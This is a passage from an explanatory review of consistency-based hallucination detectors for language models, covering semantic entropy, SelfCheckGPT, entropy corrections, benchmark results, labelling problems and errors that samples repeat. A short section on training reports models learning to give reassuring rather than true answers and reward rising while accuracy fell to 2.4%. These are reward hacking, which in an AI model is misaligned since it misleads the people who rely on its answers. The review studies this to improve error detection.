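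Hoche and colleagues then put the encoder into seven existing scoring methods and tested them on 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with questions about images. It improved 120 of the 126 results. The best existing method, a version of kernel language entropy, had a mean AUROC of 0.68, and the best method with the new encoder had 0.76. Semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73 with the new encoder, a larger gain than switching to kernel language entropy with the old comparison tool would have given.

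The gain may be smaller when answers are short. In Hoche and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the count-based version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.68 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the new encoder reached 0.85. Lamb and colleagues used a model of the same family and size, prompted it with examples to answer briefly, and got 0.76 with an ordinary NLI model. The new encoder may still have an advantage, but the figures are only roughly comparable because the studies marked answers differently.

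The training method also makes it unclear what the encoder measures, because none of the matching pairs consisted of two wrong answers. If the encoder tends to keep wrong answers apart even when they agree, its AUROC will rise, but the score will no longer measure only agreement. Hoche and colleagues give an example in which two ways of naming Madrid as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.98. This is encouraging, but a larger test on repeated wrong answers would be more convincing.

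Users who want clusters also have to choose a cut-off. The count-based version had a mean AUROC of 0.66 with a cut-off of 0.3, 0.72 with 0.5 and 0.75 with 0.7. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 for their main results to avoid tuning the method on the test data.

### Why small samples underestimate entropy

Even with perfect clusters, ten samples give only a rough estimate of how much a model's answers vary. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer 10% of the time has a true entropy of 0.33 nats. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten samples give the first answer, which makes the estimated entropy zero. With five samples, the chance is 59%.

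Sometimes the rival appears too often instead, and the estimate is too high. These overestimates don't make up for the zeros, because entropy rises steeply when a rival first appears and more slowly as the split becomes more even. The average estimate from ten samples is 0.27.

The problem gets worse when a model's answers can have many different meanings. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common one, whose third is a third as likely as the most common one, and so on. Even with only five meanings, the rarest should appear less than once, on average, in ten samples.

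Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. McCabe and colleagues borrow their methods to estimate the semantic alphabet size, the number of different meanings a model could give. If f₁ meanings appear exactly once in n samples, the estimated coverage is

C = 1 − f₁/n

Dividing the number of observed meanings by C gives an estimate of the alphabet size. In the 7–2–1 example, C is 0.9 and the estimated alphabet size is 3.3. A corrected entropy, which the ecologists Chao and Shen developed, uses the same coverage:

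H = −the sum over observed meanings of C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ]

Multiplying each meaning's share pᵢ by C leaves some probability for meanings that haven't appeared. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with this adjusted share would appear at least once in the samples. Dividing by it gives rare meanings extra weight, which compensates for meanings the samples missed. Together, the two adjustments raise the entropy of the 7–2–1 split from 0.80 to 1.00.

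For the model with a 90% answer and one rival, the correction works like this:

| Ten samples | Chance | Ordinary entropy | Corrected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 39% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 8–2 | 19% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 7–3 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| **Average, including rarer splits** | | **0.27** | **0.35** |

The corrected average is closer to the true value of 0.33, but the correction doesn't help when all ten samples agree, and it overshoots when one differs. It also magnifies clustering errors. If all ten samples mean the same thing but the tool wrongly puts one in its own cluster, the formula counts that sample as a rare meaning and raises the score from 0.33 to 0.53.

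McCabe and colleagues' version combines the coverage estimate with a graded count of meanings, calculated from the NLI model's probabilities, and normally uses whichever gives the larger alphabet size. They compared estimates from ten samples with semantic entropy calculated from 100. Their version had the smallest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 to 0.80, which means the typical error (its square root) fell from 1.3 nats to 0.9. An error of 0.9 nats is still large, because ordinary entropy from ten samples can't exceed 2.30.

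These errors matter less for ranking answers than for interpreting a particular score. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on one dataset, and AUROC hardly changed. Calibration, the match between a confidence score and the share of answers that are right, improved up to about ten samples and then levelled off. Someone who only wants to send the least certain answers to a reviewer may therefore need only five samples.

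Temperature had a larger effect in the same study. For the Qwen model on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.76 at a temperature of 1, 0.83 at 0.5, and 0.85 at a temperature that Lamb and colleagues fitted on separate questions with known answers. Farquhar and colleagues had found that sampling details made little difference. Because these findings differ, it is worth testing a few temperatures on the model in question, if the provider allows it.

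### Cheaper ways to get a score

Comparing the samples takes time on top of generating them. In Hoche and colleagues' test with 20 samples per question, the usual NLI comparisons took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Their encoder took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds because it processes each answer once instead of processing every pair, but it doesn't make generating the answers faster.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the number of samples with a Bayesian estimate of entropy. It starts from a belief about how the model's probability could be divided among K meanings, then updates that belief after each sample. If meaning j has appeared cⱼ times in N samples, the expected entropy is

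E[H] = ψ(Kα + N + 1) − the sum over all K meanings of [(α + cⱼ) / (Kα + N)] × ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is available in mathematical software, and α is the number of imaginary samples that each meaning starts with. With two possible meanings and α at 1, the expected entropy is 0.46 after two identical samples and 0.25 after ten. The ordinary estimate is zero in both cases, although ten matching answers are much better evidence of certainty than two.

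The full method doesn't require K in advance. It estimates how many meanings are typical from 200 practice questions. It also uses token probabilities, since a meaning must be at least as likely as all its sampled wordings combined. If the model gives a single wording a probability of 95%, one sample is enough to show that the entropy is low. The method keeps sampling until the variance of its entropy estimate falls below a chosen limit, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones.

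Across three models and four datasets, the Bayesian estimate from Ciosek and colleagues needed on average 59% as many samples as ordinary semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten. The advantage is largest with very few samples. For Llama-3.2 on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimate had an AUROC of 0.77 with two samples, compared with 0.70 for the count-based version, and 0.79 compared with 0.78 with five samples. Users who can't see token probabilities can still use the formula above, but Ciosek and colleagues describe those probabilities as key to their good results.

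Samples that begin with the same words can also share computation. Several answers to a question about the capital of Brazil may begin with "The capital of Brazil is", and the model would normally process those words again each time. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, store the results for earlier answers and reuse them until a new answer differs from them. This alone let them skip 57% of the token computations for Llama-2 on TriviaQA, without changing the probabilities used to sample each token.

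Making the wording less random speeds up generation further. The program lowers the temperature for words that seem unimportant to the answer, and can reuse a stored token instead of drawing a new one if the stored token's probability is above 80%. The whole system generated answers 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast, and semantic entropy's AUROC never fell by more than 0.01. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC fell more in one case, from 0.65 to 0.60 for Mistral on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

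The 80% rule needs particular caution because it can hide the variation that a consistency test is supposed to find. If the deciding token in an answer has a probability of 90%, the rule reuses it every time, and the alternatives that make up the other 10% never appear. In Gao and colleagues' breakdown, adding this rule lowered the mean AUROC from 0.70 to 0.68, and lowering the temperature for unimportant words brought it back to 0.70. Exact reuse of shared openings is safer, but it requires control of the software that runs the model and extra memory for the stored results.

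The semantic entropy probes described earlier need no repeated sampling once they are trained. Kossen and colleagues found that a probe could predict whether entropy would be high or low before the model began its answer. In one test, they gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy predictions also fell, although its training data contained no such passages.

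A probe can be trained on semantic entropy using sampled answers, without an answer key. Kossen and colleagues compared such probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were right. Both performed about equally well on familiar types of question, but on new types the entropy probes had an AUROC 0.08 to 0.11 higher for three small models. Some of the entropy probes' apparent accuracy may come from detecting the type of question, since yes-or-no questions tend to have low entropy regardless of whether the model answers correctly.

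Internal activations may contain information that the samples don't. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen model whose samples agreed on a wrong answer to a maths question while its internal state still showed signs of uncertainty. A semantic entropy probe might not flag this answer, because it is trained to treat agreement among samples as certainty. A probe trained on right and wrong answers might do better, but it would need labelled examples, and evidence from Kossen and colleagues suggests it could perform poorly on unfamiliar questions.

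## How well disagreement predicts wrong answers

Consistency tests assume that a model's sampled answers disagree more often when its answer is wrong. The first evaluations of SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy found a fairly strong link between disagreement and error. A larger comparison in 2026 found a weaker link that varied widely by task and model. The measured strength of the link also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong, and some common methods for this are poor.

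### The first results for SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

In 2023, Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators marked 761 of the 1,908 sentences as entirely wrong, 631 as partly wrong and 516 as accurate. Since 73% of the sentences contained an error, a check that flagged sentences at random would have had a precision of 73%.

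The paper's main measure is roughly the average precision as the threshold drops from flagging only the most suspect sentences to flagging all of them. It is only meaningful next to the result for random flagging:

| Sentences to find | Random flagging | GPT-3's token probabilities | SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | SelfCheckGPT with a prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any with an error | 73% | 83% | 93% | 93% |
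| Entirely wrong, in passages that were not wholly invented | 30% | 39% | 45% | 53% |
| Accurate | 27% | 54% | 66% | 67% |

The second row is closest to ordinary use, where a model knows something about the subject but gets parts of it wrong. SelfCheckGPT clearly beat random flagging there, but about half of its flags were false on average.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced GPT-3's samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so the test checked sentences against a source instead of against other samples. With the prompted model, precision on the harder cases in the second row rose from 53% to 65%, while precision for sentences with any error hardly changed.

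Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy in 2024 on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school maths. The models answered from memory, usually in about a sentence. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer. The average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for all three model families and for sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

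Two other methods scored about the same as ordinary entropy. One showed the model its main answer alongside some alternatives and measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true (0.698). The other was a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state (0.687), which scored lower on types of question not in its training data.

Semantic entropy is only meant to detect confabulations, but it beat the classifier, which could in principle learn to detect any kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that confabulations make up a large share of models' errors. Their argument depends on the classifier being a good one, and other trained classifiers have since done much better than semantic entropy.

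They also labelled the 150 claims in GPT-4's biographies true or false by hand. The version of semantic entropy for long answers ranked these claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. This is encouraging, but 150 claims from one model is a small test.

### A broader comparison in 2026

*OpenHalDet*, released in June 2026, compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. It tests every method on the same answers and labels, and gives the methods that need samples the same five per question. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions in every dataset.

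The table gives AUROC averaged over those four models. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer, so it needs token probabilities but no extra samples. The trained classifier, SAPLMA, uses the model's internal state and learns from labelled examples from the same dataset.

| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | Perplexity | Trained classifier |
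|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Answers based on retrieved text | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| News summaries | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| School maths (2 datasets) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| University-level science and maths | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Writing code (2 datasets) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Calling software tools | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
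| Multilingual reading questions | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| **All 17 datasets** | **0.60** | **0.66** | **0.68** | **0.75** |

SelfCheckGPT worked best on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92 depending on the model. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, its AUROC was about 0.67 for all four models. Both sampling methods were weak on summaries, where two accurate summaries can easily include different details.

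Semantic entropy's average of 0.60 is far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found, but *OpenHalDet* used half as many samples and a different NLI model. It also applied the method to tasks that don't suit it. The maths answers, for example, include the working, so two solutions can reach the same result without entailing each other. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.72 on maths using the same samples, so the samples contained information about errors that the entropy calculation lost.

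Another possible cause of the low scores is how *OpenHalDet* weights the samples. It uses the probability of each whole answer, and its description mentions no adjustment for length like the one Farquhar and colleagues made. Without that adjustment, one short sample can receive nearly all the weight, which pushes the entropy towards zero even when the samples disagree. Hoche and colleagues found that a better comparison model can also raise the scores.

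Differences between the lowest scores mean little. *OpenHalDet* chooses the direction of each score after seeing the test labels, so a method that rates right answers as riskier than wrong ones still gets an AUROC above 0.5. Some datasets are also too small to give precise scores. On the 33 test examples of HumanEval, a set of coding problems, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC for the smallest model was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.76. On 1,964 trivia questions, the interval was 0.83 to 0.86.

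The results also varied by model. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.70 and 0.68 on the two Llama models but 0.62 on both Qwen3 models. Self-evaluation, which asks the model whether its own answer is correct, scored slightly higher on the Qwen3 models (0.72 and 0.71) than on the Llama models (0.70 and 0.67).

Self-evaluation did better still on a larger model. *OpenHalDet* tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets, where self-evaluation averaged 0.74, compared with 0.64 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.62 for semantic entropy. Even asking the model for a confidence score between 0 and 1 scored 0.71. These methods need one extra reply instead of five or ten, so it makes sense to check that a consistency test beats them before using it.

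Perplexity takes even less compute. For 100 questions to the smallest model, it took 4.5 seconds, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy took about 440 seconds because they need extra samples. The trained classifier was the most accurate method in the table on most tasks, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal state.

*OpenHalDet* doesn't cover closed commercial models or models specialised for fields such as medicine and law. The life-science questions that Farquhar and colleagues used are the closest to a medical test in these studies, but the models they tested are now several generations old. A hospital or law firm using a frontier model from late 2026 would need to test the method on its own questions, because these results don't show whether the method would work better or worse on them.

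### Very small models and less common languages

*HalluScan* tested six detection methods on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.69, and a method that compares the claims in five samples had 0.64. Semantic entropy gave higher risk scores to correct answers than to wrong ones.

That reversal may come from pooling three subject areas in one AUROC, rather than from the models being more consistent when they were wrong. The highest error rate among the three areas was 37 times the lowest. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong in one area and 74% in another. If samples in the first area vary more, the pooled AUROC can fall below 0.5 even when the method ranks the answers within each area correctly. Calculating AUROC separately for each subject avoids this problem.

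Models also make more errors in languages with little training data. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors also perform worse in those languages. They gave factual and academic questions in English, German, Hindi and Bengali to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also asked the factual questions in Urdu. The detectors included semantic entropy, with clusters based on sentence embeddings, and a version of SelfCheckGPT that counts words.

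Detection of wrong answers usually changed much less than accuracy. On questions about capitals, such as the seat of a US county, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 86% of the time in English and 37% in Bengali, while semantic entropy's AUROC changed by about 0.04. In Hindi, accuracy was 42 percentage points lower than in English, and the AUROC changed by 0.09.

Semantic entropy can therefore still rank answers in a language the model handles badly. Datta and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the model's internal states did better than both sampling methods in every language, but they needed training examples in that language. When trained only on English, one type of classifier lost about a quarter to a third of its AUROC on the factual questions in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

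### Whether 80% agreement means an 80% chance of being right

Agreement among samples would be well calibrated if answers with 80% agreement were right 80% of the time. It would then be reasonable to treat an answer that eight of ten samples agree on as 80% likely to be correct.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured how well disagreement predicts wrong answers on 1,500 short factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA dataset. They drew 16 samples per question from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model at a temperature of 0.5. A language model grouped the answers by meaning, and each answer's confidence was the share of samples in its group, not counting refusals and unfinished replies.

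They then sorted the answers into 20 bands by confidence. If band b contains n_b of the N answers, with an average confidence of conf_b and a share acc_b correct, the calibration error is

E = √{ the sum over all bands of (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² }

The result was 0.25, so agreement typically differed from accuracy by about 25 percentage points. For example, answers with 80% agreement might be right only 55% of the time. The model's own estimates were much worse, with an error of 0.78 for the confidence it stated in words and 0.70 for the probability it gave to its answer being true.

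Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the samples agree more often without making the answer more likely to be true, so any conversion from agreement to probability applies only to the sampling settings used to estimate it.

Agreement ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.825. This figure seems to count every sampled answer, including those that disagreed with the majority, which makes the task easier. If 14 samples give the right answer and two give different wrong ones, the two wrong answers automatically get low scores. The ranking might be less accurate for a user who sees only one main answer per question.

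Calibration and ranking are separate qualities. If a model is right 40% of the time, assigning 40% confidence to every answer gives perfect calibration, but the AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are the same.

Matta and colleagues also found that agreement can break a basic rule of probability. Answering "In which country was the director of this film born?" takes two steps, identifying the director and then finding the country. Already knowing the director leaves only the second step, so it shouldn't lower confidence in the answer. But on 31% of such two-step questions, the highest agreement was lower when the prompt supplied the answer to the first step. Using agreement as a probability in further calculations could therefore give contradictory results.

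### How labels distort the results

To calculate an AUROC, researchers must first label each answer as right or wrong. For thousands of answers, they usually use a program that compares each one with a short reference answer. If the program mislabels some answers, the AUROC partly measures how well a detector predicts the program's mistakes.

One common program uses ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of this sequence by the number of words in the answer gives P, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives R. The score is

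F = 2PR / (P + R)

Many studies count an answer as correct if F is above 0.3. If the question is which country has fado as its national music and the reference is "Portugal", the answer "Fado is the national music of Portugal" shares one of its seven words with the reference, so P is 1/7, R is 1 and F is 0.25. The correct answer is therefore labelled wrong. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model answers "1 October 1997", two of the three words match, so F is 0.67 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

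*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared labels from ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini with human judgements on 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled wrong were actually wrong, versus 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Both figures are probably lower than usual, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

The detectors' measured performance depended on how answers were labeled correct or incorrect. For a Mistral model answering questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini's. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy was more stable. Its AUROC, averaged over three datasets, fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral and rose from 0.75 to 0.76 for a Llama model.

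The distortion comes largely from answer length. ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as wrong, and many detectors give long answers higher risk scores, so a detector can look accurate just by responding to length. In one experiment, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L labels from 0.85 to 0.96.

Length also has a real link with errors, since wrong answers tended to be longer and more variable in length even with the better labels. *The Illusion of Progress* therefore compares detectors with simple measures of length, using GPT-4o-mini's labels and averaging AUROC over the three datasets:

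| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in the samples' lengths | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy ranked first for both models, but its lead over the best measure of length was only about 0.02. Counting words takes almost no computation, so it is a useful baseline. If a detector can't beat it on a particular set of questions, comparing meanings is probably not worth the extra computation for those questions.

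Using entailment to label answers causes a different problem. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues described earlier, 468 of the NLI model's 474 mistakes were false alarms, largely because it treated true additions as errors. They confirmed this cause with answers that a language model had judged by the same support criterion. When they deleted the additions from those answers, the language model's false-alarm rate fell from 53% to 23%.

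A more capable judge can still wrongly flag correct answers. When told to check whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 76% of the correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17%. When told to look for contradictions and false claims instead, they flagged 15% and 11%. Two studies with equally capable judges could therefore get very different labels if the judges interpret their instructions differently.

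A short calculation shows how much such labels can matter. Let a be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and b the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Even fairly good labels can make a detector look noticeably worse than it is. For the NLI model's labels, a is 395 out of 863, or 46%, and b is 6 out of 37, or 16%, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.59. For the labels GPT-5-mini gave when it looked for contradictions and false claims, a is 85% and b is 13%, and the same detector would appear to have an AUROC of 0.72.

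When labelling mistakes are related to the scores, as with ROUGE-L and answer length, the measured AUROC can be too high. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between the AUROCs of 0.79 in 2024 and 0.60 in 2026 is due to labels. *OpenHalDet* labelled answers with GPT-4o-mini, while Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 for short answers and checked its labels against human judgements. The safest figures come from answers that people have labelled, and it is feasible to label a few hundred answers from the system someone plans to use.

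### What an AUROC near 0.8 allows

An AUROC of 0.8 doesn't mean that the test catches 80% of errors. The catch rate depends on how many false alarms the user accepts. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the trade-off looks like this:

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate at an AUROC of 0.6 | Catch rate at an AUROC of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 46% |
| 20% | 31% | 64% |
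| 30% | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 64% | 88% |

Real scores will not follow these curves exactly. With ten samples, for instance, semantic entropy can take only a limited number of values, and many answers share a score of zero. But the table shows roughly how much protection to expect.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200. A random selection would contain about 40 wrong answers. The 200 answers with the highest risk scores would contain about 102 if the scores had an AUROC of 0.8, and the error rate among the other 800 would be about 12% instead of 20%. This is a large improvement for a test that needs no source, so consistency scores are useful for deciding which answers to review, look up or withhold first.

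The scores are much less useful for deciding that an answer is safe. In this example, 98 of the 800 unreviewed answers are wrong, or about one in eight. That error rate may be acceptable for a trivia app but not for drug doses.

The error rate among the answers that pass also depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. With a detector that has an AUROC of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, about 9% of the answers that pass would be wrong if the model is right 86% of the time, as the Llama model was on English questions about capitals. With an equally good detector, about half would be wrong at the 37% accuracy the model had in Bengali.

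Lowering the threshold catches more errors, but never repeated errors, because they produce no disagreement.

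## Repeated errors and harmless disagreement

A consistency test can mislead when samples agree on a wrong answer, which makes it look reliable, or when they differ but are all acceptable, which makes good answers look doubtful. Drawing more samples fixes neither problem. If a model names KRAS G12D as sotorasib's target 97% of the time, a hundred samples will give a more precise estimate of that rate than ten would, but they won't show that the drug targets G12C.

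### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

All the samples come from the same model, so they share its faults. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes majority voting as a weak check built from the model's own distribution. Voting works if right answers are more stable than wrong ones. This is often true in arithmetic, where different lines of reasoning can reach the same result, but not when the model has a systematic bias.

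Training data is one source of such bias. If most web pages about a drug repeat the same mistake, a model can learn the mistake as firmly as it learns a fact.

A model can also make the same reasoning error every time. For example, it might assume that a 10% price rise followed by a 10% cut brings a £100 item back to £100, when the right answer is £99. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training rewards, cites a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500, a maths benchmark, and on 73% of those in the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition for school students. Some of these errors would still have produced visible disagreement, because a majority need not be unanimous.

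Training can also reward a misleading answer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. If the scorers prefer a reassuring answer to a true one, the model may learn to reassure them every time. Some researchers have rewarded answers that match the model's own most common answer. This raised one model's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9 to 40.2, but in another case that *Checking the Checkers* cites, the share of right answers fell from 44% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising.

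Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy cannot detect reward-driven "lies", misconceptions or systematic reasoning faults. They argue that these errors have different mechanisms from confabulation and need separate remedies. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar says that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

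### How well detectors find repeated errors

Tan and colleagues measured how much harder repeated errors are to detect. They used trivia and school science questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An error counted as repeated only if all 15 samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, matched the model's default answer. They tested each detector on repeated errors and on other errors separately, with equal numbers of wrong answers in both tests. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and two question sets:

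| Detector | Other errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Classifier trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows partly from the definition of a repeated error. If all the samples mean the same thing, the entropy should be zero, and no right answer can score lower. Suppose every repeated error scores exactly zero, and so does a share s of the right answers. Ties count as half, so

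AUROC = s / 2

This can't exceed 0.5, and it is 0.45 if 90% of right answers also score zero. (It can be slightly above 0.5 if, for instance, the entropy comes from a fresh set of samples.) The high scores on other errors are also partly built in, because each of those errors had at least one disagreeing sample.

The other detectors' weaker performance is more informative because they don't measure disagreement between samples. When the model judged its own answers, its AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 lower on repeated errors. Even the classifiers, which read the model's internal state, did worse on these errors. This suggests that when the model repeats an error, its internal state looks more like its state for a right answer. Some trace of the error remains, though, because the classifiers still did much better than guessing.

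Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made about as many repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. Consistency tests may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 300 errors, 60 of them repeated, and a large model makes 120, also with 60 repeated. A test that catches 60% of the other errors and no repeated ones would catch 48% of the small model's errors but only 30% of the large model's. All nine models date from 2024, so it isn't clear whether the trend has continued.

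Repeated errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. The Llama model is five times as large and probably stores more facts, so two models of similar ability might share more errors.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a cross-model probe. They put the original model's answer through a second model, trained a classifier on the second model's internal state, and combined its score with that of the original classifier:

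score = (1 − λ) × s(original model) + λ × s(second model)

They chose the weight λ on separate validation questions. Adding the second model raised the same-set classifier's AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the score from 0.83 to 0.85, and adding one with 70 billion instead raised it to 0.88. The probe needs no extra samples, but it needs labelled examples and access to the second model's internal state.

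### Errors that follow from an earlier error

One false claim in a long answer can lead to others, as in the invented biography that Fan and colleagues describe. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied such runs of errors in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. In answers with both kinds of claim, the largest model had a 50% chance of making an unsupported claim immediately after an unsupported one, compared with 29% after a supported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%.

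Chakrabarti then calculated a version of semantic entropy for each unsupported claim. An NLI model classified each of 25 other answers to the same prompt as entailing the claim, contradicting it or being neutral. The entropy over these three categories was 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that followed another fabrication than for the first in a run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also nearly four times as many later fabrications as first ones (10,900 compared with 2,858).

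Part of this drop may come from how the score works. The entropy is zero whether all 25 answers support a claim, all contradict it, or none mentions it. If a biography includes an invented prize, other answers would rarely mention it, so the NLI model would label nearly all of them neutral and the entropy would be low. The method that Bouchard and colleagues tested, which averages the probability of entailment, would give the same claim very little support and flag it. The result is therefore a clear warning about this version of semantic entropy, but weaker evidence about other consistency tests.

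Chakrabarti doesn't report the entropy of supported claims for comparison. If their entropy also falls later in an answer, the test might rank true and false claims just as well as before.

### Consistent models and medical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the more consistent ones tended to reproduce more known medical mistakes. This is a reason to be cautious about trusting one model more than another because it is more consistent.

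In this study, a model is consistent if it confirms its own output when it checks it, regardless of whether repeated samples agree. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers the new question. Scores run from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

The medical mistakes came from a collection of physician-confirmed model errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared consistency with the rate of these mistakes across 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.1 in consistency was associated with roughly 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. With only ten models, the evidence is moderate (p = 0.036).

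When the analysis compared each model only with itself, the estimated link between consistency and mistakes shrank by almost 90% and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). A hospital that already uses one of these models therefore can't use the model's consistency on different concepts to predict where it will make mistakes.

The link across models between consistency and mistakes may also have a simpler explanation, which is that some models tend to say yes. The link became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one of their 12 tests, the one that measures whether a model endorses its own answer when the explanation is incomplete. A model that readily approves incomplete explanations would score as consistent on this test, and might also give medical advice that leaves out a safety warning. They acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency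 to say yes. The study is also observational, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

### Whether training narrows a model's answers

After training a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, developers train it further on example replies, on people's preferences between replies, or with reinforcement learning. If this later training makes the model repeat its most likely answer, right or wrong, a consistency test has less disagreement to measure.

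Suppose a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time when that answer is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Ten samples would all give that answer in about 11% of cases where it is right and 0.1% of cases where it is wrong. If further training raises the two rates to 99% and 97%, all ten samples would agree in about 90% and 74% of cases. Right answers are still more stable, but ten samples will often be too few to show the difference.

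*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a problem. It predicts that after the first stage of training, the share of a model's sampled answers with a given meaning should roughly match the chance that this meaning is right. The prediction holds only if the model can predict, from the question alone, which answers it is likely to give. The theory doesn't predict a match for models trained with reinforcement learning or on preferences, though it doesn't rule one out.

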